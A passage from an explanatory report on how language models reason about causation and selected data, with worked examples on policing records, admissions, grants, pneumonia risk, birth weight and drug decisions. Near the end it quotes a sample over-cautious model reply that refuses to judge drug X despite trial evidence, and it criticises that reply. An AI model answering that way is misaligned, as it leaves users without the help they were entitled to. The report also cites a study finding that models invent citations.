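The prompt said only that the product "is currently priced at" a certain amount, which could mean either that the price was observed or that someone had set it for the experiment. Gui and Toubia point out that the right answer is P(Y | X) under the first reading and P(Y | do(X)) under the second, and no model can give both answers correctly if the prompts are identical. The same ambiguity could affect advice on public transport. Told only that a bus fare is $4, a model might answer as if the fare were charged in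 a large city where many people depend on buses, and so underestimate how many passengers elsewhere would stop riding if their fare rose to $4.

Here too, adding details helped only up to a point, with errors falling and then rising as Gui and Toubia expanded each shopper's description from 14 characteristics to 30. They suggest that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When a prompt for Coca-Cola included a competitor's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often give little attention to such comparisons.

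Telling the models that the price was random worked better, reducing the error by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still too large for setting a price. The new prompt also told the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behaviour instead of as a customer, so mentioning randomisation may not explain all of the improvement.

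Training GPT-4o mini on the human answers reduced its error much further, to 13 points without mention of randomisation and 11 with it. Gui and Toubia then added records of Amazon purchases to the training data, which left out decisions not to buy. The error rose from 13 to 23 points for the model trained without information on how prices were set, but only from 11 to 12 for the one trained with it.

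A researcher simulating the training programme could similarly tell the model that the government assigned places by lottery. Winning or losing a place would then be no evidence of motivation. The researcher should still ask about people's traits from before the lottery, in case the model makes the winners more motivated anyway.

### How wording affects the advice

Advice can also go wrong because the research behind it uses causal language that its evidence doesn't support. *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (Isch, Dörr and colleagues, 2026; described in detail by Silicon Canals) classified 194,631 articles based on cross-sectional data, which record each person or organisation only once. Such data usually can't establish a cause, but 46% of the articles used causal language about their results in the title or abstract. The study excluded research with stronger designs,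 so 46% isn't the rate for social science as a whole.

They then gave 1,105 American graduates one of 28 abstracts, in its original form or with changes, and asked most of them to summarise what the study had found. They also ran the abstracts through GPT-4.1. The table shows how often the summaries made a causal claim:

| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
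| Original, with a note that the study couldn't establish a cause | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, with the note and AI feedback on the problem | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten without causal wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

The note had no statistically significant effect on people's summaries, while the rewrite had the largest effect. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern. The note had a strong effect on its summaries, but it still made a causal claim in nine out of ten summaries of abstracts that contained none. A warning to the model and careful wording for the official may therefore both be useful.

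Even with the rewrite, about half of people's summaries still made causal claims. None of the changes significantly affected people's answers to whether changing one factor would change the other. Policymakers need to answer that question, so a carefully worded summary doesn't guarantee that its reader will draw the right conclusion.

It's hard to tell from a poll whether people think a link is causal. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) reports an experiment on claims about autism and Tylenol, a painkiller. People agreed at similar rates that Tylenol "causes" autism, that it "increases risk" and that there is "a mere link", although those with a college degree were less likely to agree with "causes". People may still understand the phrases differently, since anyone who believes that Tylenol causes autism has reason to agree with all three. Either way, an official who knows only that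 people agree with "increases risk" can't tell how many of them think Tylenol causes autism.

Officials often want research in plain language, but asking a model for it can make the summary less accurate. Isch and colleagues had five models summarise 100 articles each. When the models were asked for an eighth-grade reading level or for the findings' real-world significance, the summaries from all five contained unqualified causal claims more often than the abstracts did. Asking for caution reduced the average rate to 5%, though it didn't help GPT-4.1. Since all the articles used cross-sectional data, the experiment couldn't show whether asking for caution would also make models understate the well-supported conclusions of a randomised trial.

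## Checking advice on fairness

Suppose police officers have 1,000 encounters with people from group A and 1,000 with people from group B. An encounter means that an officer sees someone, whether or not the officer stops them. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious, such as fighting, and 200 are doing something minor, such as jaywalking. Officers stop everyone who is fighting, but they stop jaywalkers only from group B:

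| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious conduct | 100, force in 50 | 100, force in 50 |
| Stops for minor conduct | None | 200, force in 20 |
| Force per stop | 50% | 23% |
| Force per encounter | 5% | 7% |

Belonging to group B raises a person's risk of force from 5% to 7%, because officers stop people in group B for things they ignore in group A. Those extra stops add 20 uses of force, but they also add 180 stops without force, which lower group B's rate per stop. Police records normally cover only stops, so they would show force more than twice as often per stop for group A. A language model given those records might conclude that officers are biased against group A.

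Being stopped is a collider here because it depends on both a person's group and their conduct. Everyone in group A who was stopped has done something serious, while most people in group B who were stopped have not.

If officers ignored group B's jaywalkers too, uses of force against group B would fall from 70 to 50, the same as for group A. But the share of stops involving force would rise from 23% to 50%, so city officials who judged the police by that rate would think the reform had made things worse.

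### Correcting New York's records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, use a similar example to criticise studies that look for racial bias only among people the police have stopped. They define the effect of race by imagining that the officer had met a comparable person of another race, in the same place and behaving in the same way. To estimate this effect for the minority civilians whom officers stopped, they add a correction to the usual comparison:

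effect = (minority force rate − white force rate) + ρ × white force rate

Both rates are per stop, and ρ is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. If group B is the minority in the example, ρ is 200/300, and the effect is (0.233 − 0.50) + 0.667 × 0.50 = 0.067, or 20 of the 300 stops. This matches the 20 uses of force against jaywalkers.

ρ can't be calculated from real stop records, because they leave out the people officers let pass. Knox and colleagues took their values from two earlier studies of New York. One implied that differences in past arrest rates couldn't explain 32% of stops of Black people. The other found that stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than similar stops of Black people. This suggests that officers stopped Black people on weaker grounds, and implies a ρ of at least 34%.

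Knox and colleagues then reanalysed about five million stops from 2003 to 2013. Officers had used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The usual comparison implied that 10% of those incidents would not have happened to a white person, and the corrected figure was 39%.

The correction assumes that officers record every use of force and never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass. It also assumes that force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in discriminatory ones. Finally, it assumes that officers meet minority and white people in comparable situations, once the analysis accounts for recorded circumstances such as place and time.

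The assumption about force could fail if the officers who are quickest to stop jaywalkers are also the quickest to use force. Suppose they used force in 120 of the 200 minor stops instead of 20, and would have treated anyone they stopped the same way. Group B's rate per stop would then be 57%, compared with 50% for group A. From the records, officers would appear to discriminate after making a stop, even though they discriminated only in deciding whom to stop.

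Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, avoid the need for ρ by estimating a ratio:

risk ratio per encounter = risk ratio per stop × (minority-to-white ratio among stops ÷ minority-to-white ratio among encounters)

For groups A and B, this gives 0.467 × (3 ÷ 1) = 1.4, which is 7% divided by 5%. Among people stopped in New York, Black people were 1.29 times as likely as white people to experience force. After the correction, the ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which outside data Zhao and colleagues used to estimate whom officers encounter.

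Those ratios are rough because none of the outside sources counts encounters. The figure of 13.6 comes from a survey of the metropolitan population, and the correction accounts for a factor of more than ten. Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for this purpose because police often stop people who live elsewhere. The census counted only 25 residents in the precinct that covers Central Park, for instance.

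Selection can also distort comparisons between places. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) estimates that Black people are 1.38 times as likely to experience force in a precinct where 20% of residents are Black as in one where 80% are. Before the correction for selection, their risk appeared higher in the precinct with more Black residents.

*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) examines the assumption that officers meet minority and white civilians in comparable situations. Officers who patrol blocks with more minority residents might use force more readily on everyone. Minority civilians would then experience more force even if no officer treated the two groups differently.

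They looked at stops of young men in New York and compared encounters in similar places, times and circumstances. They set ρ at 34% and assumed that every encounter in the same context was equally likely to involve a minority civilian. Under that assumption, they found clear evidence of discrimination in the use of force. The result was no longer statistically significant once they allowed the odds to differ by a factor of 1.33, which is the difference between a 50% and a 57% chance that an encounter involves a minority civilian. Census data suggest that most of the areas are mixed enough for such differences to occur, but don't show whether they do.

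This makes the finding fragile, but it isn't evidence that officers treat everyone alike. Leavitt and colleagues point out that even when the data are compatible with zero effect, most of the other compatible effects involve more force against minority civilians.

What a city should do depends on the cause. Leavitt and colleagues suggest de-escalation training and clearer rules on force if officers respond differently to minority civilians, but changes to deployment if the police send the officers most prone to force to minority areas.

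### When someone else makes the next decision

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that biased records can still be useful for studying later decisions. Suppose a prosecutor reads police reports and decides whom to charge. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but the prosecutor sees each report only after the arrest. A researcher can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have treated the same arrested person differently if the report had given another race:

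E(charge if described as Black − charge if described as white | arrested)

A comparison of arrested people can estimate this average effect under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. This condition requires that, among arrested people with the same recorded circumstances, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. It holds if the prosecutor relies only on the report and the person's criminal history, and the researcher has both. The comparison also requires people of both races in each set of circumstances.

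If the records gave the reason for each stop, they would show that officers used force in half of the serious stops in both group A and group B. That suggests officers don't discriminate after a serious stop. Minor stops couldn't be compared, because officers made none in group A. Discriminatory stops would still leave group B at greater risk of force, so "officers treat people alike once they stop them for fighting" and "officers' discrimination exposes group B to more force" could both be true.

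Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argued in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a reply to an earlier draft, that subset ignorability holds only if different biases happen to cancel out exactly. If officers stop white people only for assault but also stop minority people for jaywalking, the two groups of stopped people are unlikely to face the same risk of force. Controlling for recorded information may not solve this, because an officer's suspicion can affect both the stop and the use of force without being accurately reported.

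This objection is convincing for police officers, but less so for a prosecutor when the researcher can read the prosecutor's whole file. In a later version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination is hard to measure when the same person makes both decisions, and mention officers' use of force in particular. A model should therefore find out whether the user is asking about the second decision alone or the combined effect of both.

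### Admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Because each department chose its own students, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, compared men and women within departments. These are the figures for the six largest:

| Department | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
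| A | 825 applied, 62% admitted | 108 applied, 82% admitted |
| B | 560 applied, 63% admitted | 25 applied, 68% admitted |
| C | 325 applied, 37% admitted | 593 applied, 34% admitted |
| D | 417 applied, 33% admitted | 375 applied, 35% admitted |
| E | 191 applied, 28% admitted | 393 applied, 24% admitted |
| F | 373 applied, 6% admitted | 341 applied, 7% admitted |
| All six | 2,691 applied, 45% admitted | 1,835 applied, 30% admitted |

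Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. But about half of the men and only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Weighting each department by its total number of applicants gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Across the whole university, Bickel and colleagues found a small bias in favour of women after taking departments into account.

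We therefore can't infer from the overall gap that admissions committees preferred men, or from the adjusted figures that women faced no discrimination. Unlike funding for the 1,000 firms, which was a confounder, department is a step between an applicant's sex and the result, since sex can influence where someone applies. Comparing applicants within departments leaves out the effect of whatever led women to apply to departments that rejected most people.

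Comparing men and women within departments is appropriate for testing whether committees treated them differently, but not for testing whether being a woman reduced someone's chance of a graduate education. Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and earlier schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The comparison would hide that effect, as well as the effect of any professors discouraging women from applying to department A.

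Equal admission rates within a department don't prove that its committee was fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to one department. Half of the men have strong academic records, but all of the women do, because advisers told weaker women not to apply. The committee admits 80% of the strong men, 20% of the weak men and 50% of the women. It admits half of each sex, yet a strong woman has a much worse chance than an equally strong man. The advisers' discrimination hides the committee's discrimination by leaving only strong women in the applicant pool.

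### Dutch research grants

*Gender contributes to personal research funding success in the Netherlands* (Van der Lee and Ellemers, 2015) reported that a Dutch funding programme had approved 17.7% of men's applications and 14.9% of women's. Du and colleagues, who built the CausalPitfalls test, gave language models these data and asked whether the data showed a bias in favour of men. Every model they tested answered incorrectly. Some responses attributed the gap to gender, while others cited Simpson's paradox, which would mean the gap came from women applying in more competitive fields.

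The test is directly relevant and shows that models can make both errors, but Du and colleagues don't name the models tested or say how many responses contained each error.

In their own analysis, Du and colleagues found that women had not applied disproportionately in the more competitive fields, and that the differences between men and women in the nine fields were no larger than chance would produce. The gap was statistically significant only in medical sciences, and they think this was probably chance as well. Even with no bias in any field, the probability that at least one of nine independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

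But they may have been too quick to dismiss the mix of fields. Weighting each field by its total number of applications, as for the Berkeley departments, changes the success rates to 17.5% for men and 15.9% for women, which shrinks the gap from 2.8 percentage points to 1.6. The gap doesn't reverse, so this isn't Simpson's paradox in the strict sense, but a model that mentioned the mix of fields would have been partly right.

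The analysis also can't rule out bias. With about 2,800 applications, the margin of error for the overall gap runs from almost zero to more than 5 points. Success rates also don't measure the quality of the proposals. If the women who applied were stronger candidates than the men, equal success rates would be a sign of discrimination, as in the department with the discouraging advisers. The best answer to Du and colleagues' question is that the figures don't establish a bias in favour of men. A model would be overcorrecting if it added that the funder treated women fairly.

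### Blaming the group and blaming selection

A model can make two opposite mistakes when someone asks why officers use force in half of their stops of people from group A. The first is to answer that people from group A are more aggressive. This treats "from group A" as an explanation, when the phrase only specifies whose stops the figure covers. In the example, the same number of people in each group were fighting, and the rates differ because officers ignored group A's jaywalkers.

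The opposite mistake is to answer that the records cover only people whom officers stopped, so the difference is "just selection" and there is no sign of discrimination. The records are indeed selective, but the selection was itself discriminatory. It exposed group B to 20 extra uses of force while making officers seem gentler with that group. A model that notices a selection problem should therefore ask who did the selecting, and on what grounds. A better reply would be:

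> These figures can't show which group officers treat worse, because they leave out everyone the officers saw but didn't stop. If officers stop people from group B for less serious conduct, force per stop will look low for group B even if its members face more force overall. Do you have the reason for each stop, or an estimate of how many people from each group the officers encountered?

Apart from the Dutch case, no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often language models make these mistakes about discrimination. A tester could adapt the prosecutor example. In both of the following prompts, prosecutors charge 60% of several thousand arrested people whose reports describe them as Black, and 50% of those described as white. The question is whether the race stated in a report affects the prosecutors' decisions.

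| How the reports came to state a race | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The arresting officers recorded it | The information doesn't settle it |
| Researchers assigned it at random before the prosecutors read the reports | Yes |

If a model answered the second prompt by warning that the arrests may have been biased, it would be overcorrecting. The researchers assigned the stated race after the arrests, so biased arrests can't explain the difference in charging. The result would still apply only to people like those the police had arrested.

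The tester should also run each prompt with the races swapped and with invented group names. A model might judge a gap by what it has learned about the groups, much as some models judged the drink called UltraSugar by its name. If its answer to the first prompt changes when only the names do, it isn't relying on the evidence.

### Four questions to ask

Suppose a company offers jobs to 40% of the women and 25% of the men it interviews, and a manager asks a model whether the company favours women. Four questions can help the model avoid both mistakes.

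1. Who got into the data? The figures cover only people who had an interview. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied, and a recruiter interviewed 50 of the women and 160 of the men, then 20 women and 40 men received offers. A male applicant was twice as likely as a female applicant to get one. The model should ask for the number of applicants, which most companies will have. Police rarely have the equivalent, so Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record every passing car and then matching the cars to records of stops.

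2. Who made each decision? The recruiter chose whom to interview, and a panel chose whom to hire. If the recruiter turned away qualified women, training the panel would not correct that. The high success rate of the women who reached the panel might even be a result of the recruiter's bias, if only exceptional women got through.

3. What does the comparison hold constant? Comparing only people with interviews leaves out the recruiter's decisions. Adjusting for candidates' past performance ratings could hide discrimination too, if their previous managers marked women down. But leaving out relevant qualifications could make a fair recruiter look biased. The model should consider whether discrimination could have affected a variable before recommending an adjustment for it.

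4. Which fairness question does the user want answered? The manager might want to know whether the panel treats equally qualified candidates alike, or whether being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of a job at this company. The manager might also think that a gap between 2% and 4% is unacceptable whatever its cause. That is partly a question of values, which no causal estimate can settle.

From these figures, the model can tell the manager that women did better once they had an interview, but men were more likely to get one and more likely to be hired overall. To find out whether the recruiter discriminated, the company could hide names and other signs of sex on a random half of the next applications and see whether women get a larger share of the interviews in that half than in the other.

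## Checking advice on risk

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers use "risk factor" both for causes of an outcome and for predictors, which help to forecast it whether or not they cause it. Yellow fingertips, for example, predict gum disease, but cleaning them won't prevent it. A language model therefore needs to check whether the user wants a forecast or is deciding what to do, because a figure that gives an accurate forecast can lead to a dangerous decision.

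### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One system, which learned human-readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below the average.

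About 11% of all the pneumonia patients died. The paper doesn't give a death rate for asthmatics, so suppose that 5% die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A hospital that expects 1,000 asthmatics with pneumonia next year can forecast 50 deaths, and the forecast will be right if its doctors keep treating them the same way. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* makes a similar point about an insurer that wants to predict deaths to set its prices.

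Now suppose the hospital treats patients at home if their predicted risk is below 8%. It would send all the asthmatics home, and 200 of them would die. The forecast uses P(death | asthma), which is 5%, but the decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 20%.

Asthma did lower the death rate in one way, by prompting doctors to provide intensive care, so it is too simple to say that the system mistook a predictor for a cause. The danger is in treating the low death rate as a reason to withdraw the care that produced it. A model advising the hospital has to estimate the effect of sending asthmatics home rather than the effect of asthma.

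The project's most accurate systems were neural networks, whose workings people couldn't read. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma problem in the networks, but they didn't know what similar patterns might remain. For example, if pregnant women also got especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that made the same mistake about asthma but let them see and change the weight given to each characteristic.

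Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspect these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. This is probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem healthy, so a missing result helps predict survival even though cancelling tests wouldn't save lives.

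Correcting the weight for asthma is harder than finding the problem. Setting it to zero would give asthmatics roughly the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, which in the example might be about 11%, still far below the 20% who would die at home. The right weight can't be estimated from the data if nearly all asthmatics received intensive care. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) notes that collecting the missing data would be unethical, so someone with medical knowledge has to choose the weight.

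Intensive care may be only part of the explanation. Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, so some may have arrived with milder pneumonia. Doctors might also diagnose pneumonia more readily in people with asthma, which would add mild cases to the records. In either case, treating asthmatics at home would be less dangerous than in the example, but we can't tell how much less from their death rate in hospital.

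### The birth-weight paradox

Smoking in pregnancy makes low birth weight more likely, and babies with low birth weight are more likely to die. Yet Yerushalmy found decades ago that among these small babies, smokers' babies died less often than nonsmokers'. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reports that later studies confirmed this. Above about 3,000 grams, smokers' babies died more often, as they did across all weights combined.

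A causal diagram can explain how this could happen even if smoking harms every baby:

smoking → low birth weight ← birth defect → death

The causal diagram also has arrows from smoking and from low birth weight to death. Low birth weight is a collider because both smoking and birth defects can cause it, so looking only at small babies creates an association between smoking and birth defects. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes VanderWeele's explanation. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking is probably why the baby is small. If she didn't, there must be another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous.

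These invented figures show the effect:

| | Mother doesn't smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with a birth defect | 200 babies, 40 die (20%) | 200 babies, 50 die (25%) |
| Small, no defect | 200 babies, 2 die (1%) | 1,000 babies, 20 die (2%) |
| All small babies | 400 babies, 42 die (10.5%) | 1,200 babies, 70 die (5.8%) |
| Normal weight | 9,600 babies, 48 die (0.5%) | 8,800 babies, 88 die (1%) |
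| All babies | 10,000 babies, 90 die (0.9%) | 10,000 babies, 158 die (1.6%) |

Smoking raises the death rate for small babies with a defect, for small babies without one and for babies of normal weight. But half of the non-smokers' small babies have a defect, compared with a sixth of the smokers', so the smokers' small babies have a lower death rate overall. A doctor who knows only that a newborn is small could correctly take the mother's smoking as a hopeful sign, but telling a woman expecting a small baby to smoke would be terrible advice.

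The diagram shows that unmeasured causes could produce the paradox, but not that they are common or deadly enough to do so. If the defect killed only 2% of the non-smokers' affected babies and 3% of the smokers', death rates among small babies would be 1.5% and 2.2%, and the paradox would disappear. Smoking could also conceivably protect some small babies. The higher death rate among all smokers' babies shows no sign of a general benefit, but doesn't rule out a benefit for a few.

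Another explanation is that the comparison leaves out babies who are still in the womb. Similar reversals appear between twins and single babies and between older and younger mothers, often when researchers compare babies born at the same stage of pregnancy. Suppose 10,000 twins and 10,000 single babies are still in the womb at 30 weeks. That week, 500 of the twins are born and 25 of those die, while 50 of the single babies are born and 5 of those die. Twins have a lower death rate per birth (5%, compared with 10% for single babies) but a higher death rate among all babies in the womb at the start of the week (0.25%, compared with 0.05%).

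*Towards a unified perinatal theory* explains that supporters of this second way of counting, called "fetuses at risk", attribute the paradox to a non-causal model. Such a model can still be useful for prognosis. Their account is partly compatible with the collider diagram, since both treat babies born small or early as an unusual group. Their remedy is to count everyone still in the womb, whereas the collider account calls for measuring the other causes of low birth weight.

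### Who got a COVID test

Early in the pandemic, health workers could seem less likely than others to become severely ill with COVID-19. Griffith and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of British testing before late April 2020, in which only health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care could get a test.

Suppose that 1,000 health workers and 10,000 other people catch the virus, and that 10% of the health workers and 5% of the others become severely ill. If all the infected health workers get tested, but only the severely ill among the others do, the records will contain 1,000 health workers, 10% of them severely ill, and 500 others, all severely ill. Health workers will appear to have a tenth of the other group's risk of severe illness, when they actually have twice the risk. This is a form of Berkson's paradox, with testing as the collider.

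Real testing was less clear-cut but far from random. Griffith and colleagues looked at UK Biobank, a health study with 486,967 participants, of whom 1,410 had data on COVID tests. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with having been tested, including medications, blood pressure and air pollution. Among tested people, any of these might therefore appear to affect the risk of infection even if it didn't. Studies of hospital patients have a similar problem. *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* notes that only about 15% of cases, the most severe, need hospital care.

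Besides selective testing, health workers may look safe because they are younger or fitter than the other patients, or get treatment sooner. Testing a random sample of people, whatever their job or symptoms, would remove the distortion from selective testing. Any remaining difference could then be due to age, fitness or treatment.

The distorted figures can still give good forecasts if the same kind of people keep getting tested. Griffith and colleagues explain that a model that predicts test results in London should also work in north-east England if both places select people for testing in the same way. In the example, a hospital could use people's jobs to predict how many of those it tests will need a bed, but a nurse at home couldn't use the same figures to judge how dangerous it would be to catch the virus.

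### Funds that stayed open

Some figures from selected samples are unreliable even as forecasts. An investor who looks up the past returns of today's funds misses the funds that have closed. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites a 1995 study that found that leaving out closed funds overstated returns by 1% to 2% a year, and a 1996 study that put the figure at 1.4%.

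At 7% a year, $10,000 grows to about $38,700 in 20 years, compared with only about $29,700 at 5.6%. The hospital knows who has asthma when it makes its forecast, but an investor can't know which funds will still be open in 20 years. A model should therefore base its forecast on every fund that was available at the start, including those that later closed.

After correcting for survivorship bias, a 1997 study found that past performance largely stopped predicting future performance. This counts against the possibility that the survivors have better managers, which would make their past returns a useful guide.

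### Should I take it?

Suppose someone with chronic migraines asks a model whether to take drug X. They explain that in their online support group, 60% of the people who have taken X for a year say their attacks have halved, compared with 30% of those who have never taken it.

The model should first work out who the figures include. A figure for people "who have taken drug X for a year" leaves out everyone who stopped sooner. Suppose 150 people started X and 50 of them stopped within the year without improving. If 60 of the remaining 100 improved, the improvement rate is 60% among those who took X for the full year, but 40% among everyone who started it.

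The next step is to check what determined who took the drug. Doctors might offer it mainly to people with mild migraines, making it look better than it is, or only to people whom nothing else has helped, making it look worse. In one story from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, patients who receive a drug die more often because doctors give it to the sickest patients when other treatments fail. People also tend to start a treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway through regression to the mean.

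The model also needs to identify which risk or benefit the figure describes. "X halves the risk" could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and a drug with unpleasant side effects might be worth taking only in the first case. The model should check, too, that 60% is the share of X's users who improved. Confusing this with the share of improved people who used X is the inverse fallacy.

Finally, it should look for a randomised trial in people with the same condition, preferably one that reports results for everyone who started, including those who stopped taking the drug. Suppose such a trial has 1,000 people, and attacks halved for 40% of those assigned to X and 30% of those assigned to a placebo.

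The user should check that any study the model cites exists. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for papers supporting medical causal claims. Gemini Pro did best, but only 28 of the 48 papers it cited were real, and only 21 supported the claim. Mistral cited 46 papers, and none existed. These models are now old, and several didn't search the web.

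A bad answer would be:

> Yes. X doubles your chance of improving, from 30% to 60%, so it is well worth taking.

An over-cautious answer would be:

> Correlation doesn't imply causation. Your group's figures can't show whether X works, so I can't say whether it would help you. I suggest consulting a doctor.

Everything in the second answer about the group's figures is true, but it ignores the trial, which gives good evidence that X works. A better answer would be:

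> X could help, but probably less than your group's figures suggest, because they leave out people who gave up on it. In a randomized trial of 1,000 people, attacks halved for 40% of those on X and 30% of those on a placebo, so about one more person in ten improved on X than on the placebo. Whether it is worth trying depends on the side effects and on what you have already tried. Your doctor can check whether X is safe with your other medicines and agree with you on a date to decide whether it is working.

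If no trial existed, the model's answer should include that fact. It could still include a suggestion to discuss X with a doctor if the drug was cheap and safe, since X might work even without good evidence that it does.

The same checks apply when someone wants to stop a treatment. Griffith and colleagues discuss a British app for reporting COVID-19 symptoms. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a type of high blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report an infection, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. Among people who had taken a COVID test, the drugs seemed mildly protective, but that evidence was too weak to establish a link.

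People on these drugs may watch their health closely and so be more likely to use the app, and people with symptoms may be more likely to report on their health. The app's researchers found that this selection could explain the whole association. But the drugs might also have increased the risk of infection, or their users might have differed in ways the researchers hadn't measured. ACE inhibitors can also cause a dry cough, which is easy to mistake for a symptom of COVID. Guidelines continued to recommend the drugs because of their known benefits for the heart and lungs, so a model should have told a worried user to keep taking them unless a doctor advised otherwise.

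### Tests on medical and financial risk

No published test appears to have varied how patients or investments were selected and then checked whether a language model's advice on risk changed accordingly. The closest results come from tests of whether models accept causal claims about medicine.

Ahmed and colleagues took 17 claims, such as "diabetes causes renal disease", from a study of diabetic patients who repeatedly visited emergency departments. Four clinicians had judged 11 of them true and 6 false. Most of the language models tested accepted all 11 true claims, but every model also accepted at least half of the false ones. Accepting every claim would have scored 65%, and the best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 82%. GPT-4o rejected 5 of the true claims and accepted 3 of the false ones.

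The test included only six false claims, so one answer changes a model's score on them by 17 percentage points. The prompt also told the models they were trying to provide evidence for the claim, which may have encouraged them to accept it. Because the models saw the claims without the patient data, the test can't show how they handle a selected sample.

In the causal-illusion experiment from *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, models were given data in which treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, but the researchers didn't vary how patients came to receive the treatment. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) suggests another reason not to treat every favourable rating as an error. In a similar task, people spontaneously assumed that the untreated patients had been less ill or had stronger immunity. If that were true,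 equal recovery rates would mean that the treatment had helped. A model might make the same assumption, so a tester should either ask it to explain its rating or tell it that treatment was assigned at random.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, did vary selection, but in the training data of a diagnostic tool that wasn't a language model. The tool helped 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. When its training data contained too many cases of dengue, people were worse at judging when to rely on its advice. This is evidence about how selected data can affect a tool's users, and says little about whether a language model would notice the selection.

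*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* included one business-risk scenario about selection bias, in which firms that adopted AI had lower labour costs but also differed in size and industry. None of the 40 responses to the request for practical advice mentioned a specific problem with inferring a cause. But every scenario in the study had a flaw that ruled out a causal conclusion, so the result can't show whether the models would answer differently if the selection problem were removed.

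*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that financial tests of language models may include only companies that survived. A model that underestimates the risk of bankruptcy could then score well, because the test contains no bankruptcies.

The pneumonia case could be turned into a more direct test using the format of *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), in which a model reads what happened to patients after a treatment and judges whether a statement such as "The treatment was effective" follows. Since models may have read about the asthma case, a tester could invent a condition and state that 5% of pneumonia patients with that condition die, compared with 11% of the others, and that hospitals give them intensive care. One prompt would ask how many of next year's 1,000 patients with the condition will die if their care stays the same (about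 50). Another would ask whether the death rate shows that they would be safe at home (no). A third would describe a trial in which doctors randomly assigned several thousand patients with mild pneumonia to hospital or home, with equally few deaths in both groups. A model that still refused to recommend home care for similar patients would be overcorrecting.

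## Training and prompting models to keep the two apart

Researchers have tried to improve models' causal reasoning by changing the prompt, which takes almost no effort, by having a second model criticise the answer, which takes a few more calls, and by training, which takes data, computing power and time. They have mostly tested these methods on related tasks, such as calculating the effect of an intervention from a diagram in the prompt. Few of the results show directly whether a model would stop recommending boldness on the grounds that most survivors were bold.

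### Better prompts

CLadder, released in 2023, included a prompt for causal questions. In the version that Yu and Zhou reproduce, the model must identify the causal structure, decide whether the question is observational, interventional or counterfactual, identify what to adjust for, and compute the answer. Instructions like these helped GPT-4 much more with association than with interventions. Also, no step has the model check how the cases got into the data, which is essential when the figures come from a selected sample. The model might even choose a collider as the variable to adjust for.

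A prompt for selected figures could be:

> 1. Is the question about what is true of these cases, or about what would happen if someone changed something?
> 2. Who is in the data, who is missing, and what decided that?
> 3. Draw the causes as arrows, including any arrows into whatever decided who is in the data.
> 4. What comparison would answer the question, and can you make it with these data?
> 5. Answer the question. If the evidence supports a causal claim, make it.

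For a founder with a list of survivors, the model should recognise that the question is about a change and that the list leaves out every firm that closed. Its diagram should have an arrow from survival to being on the list. The founder needs to compare the survival rates of bold and cautious firms with similar funding, which the list doesn't allow. The last instruction is meant to discourage overcorrection.

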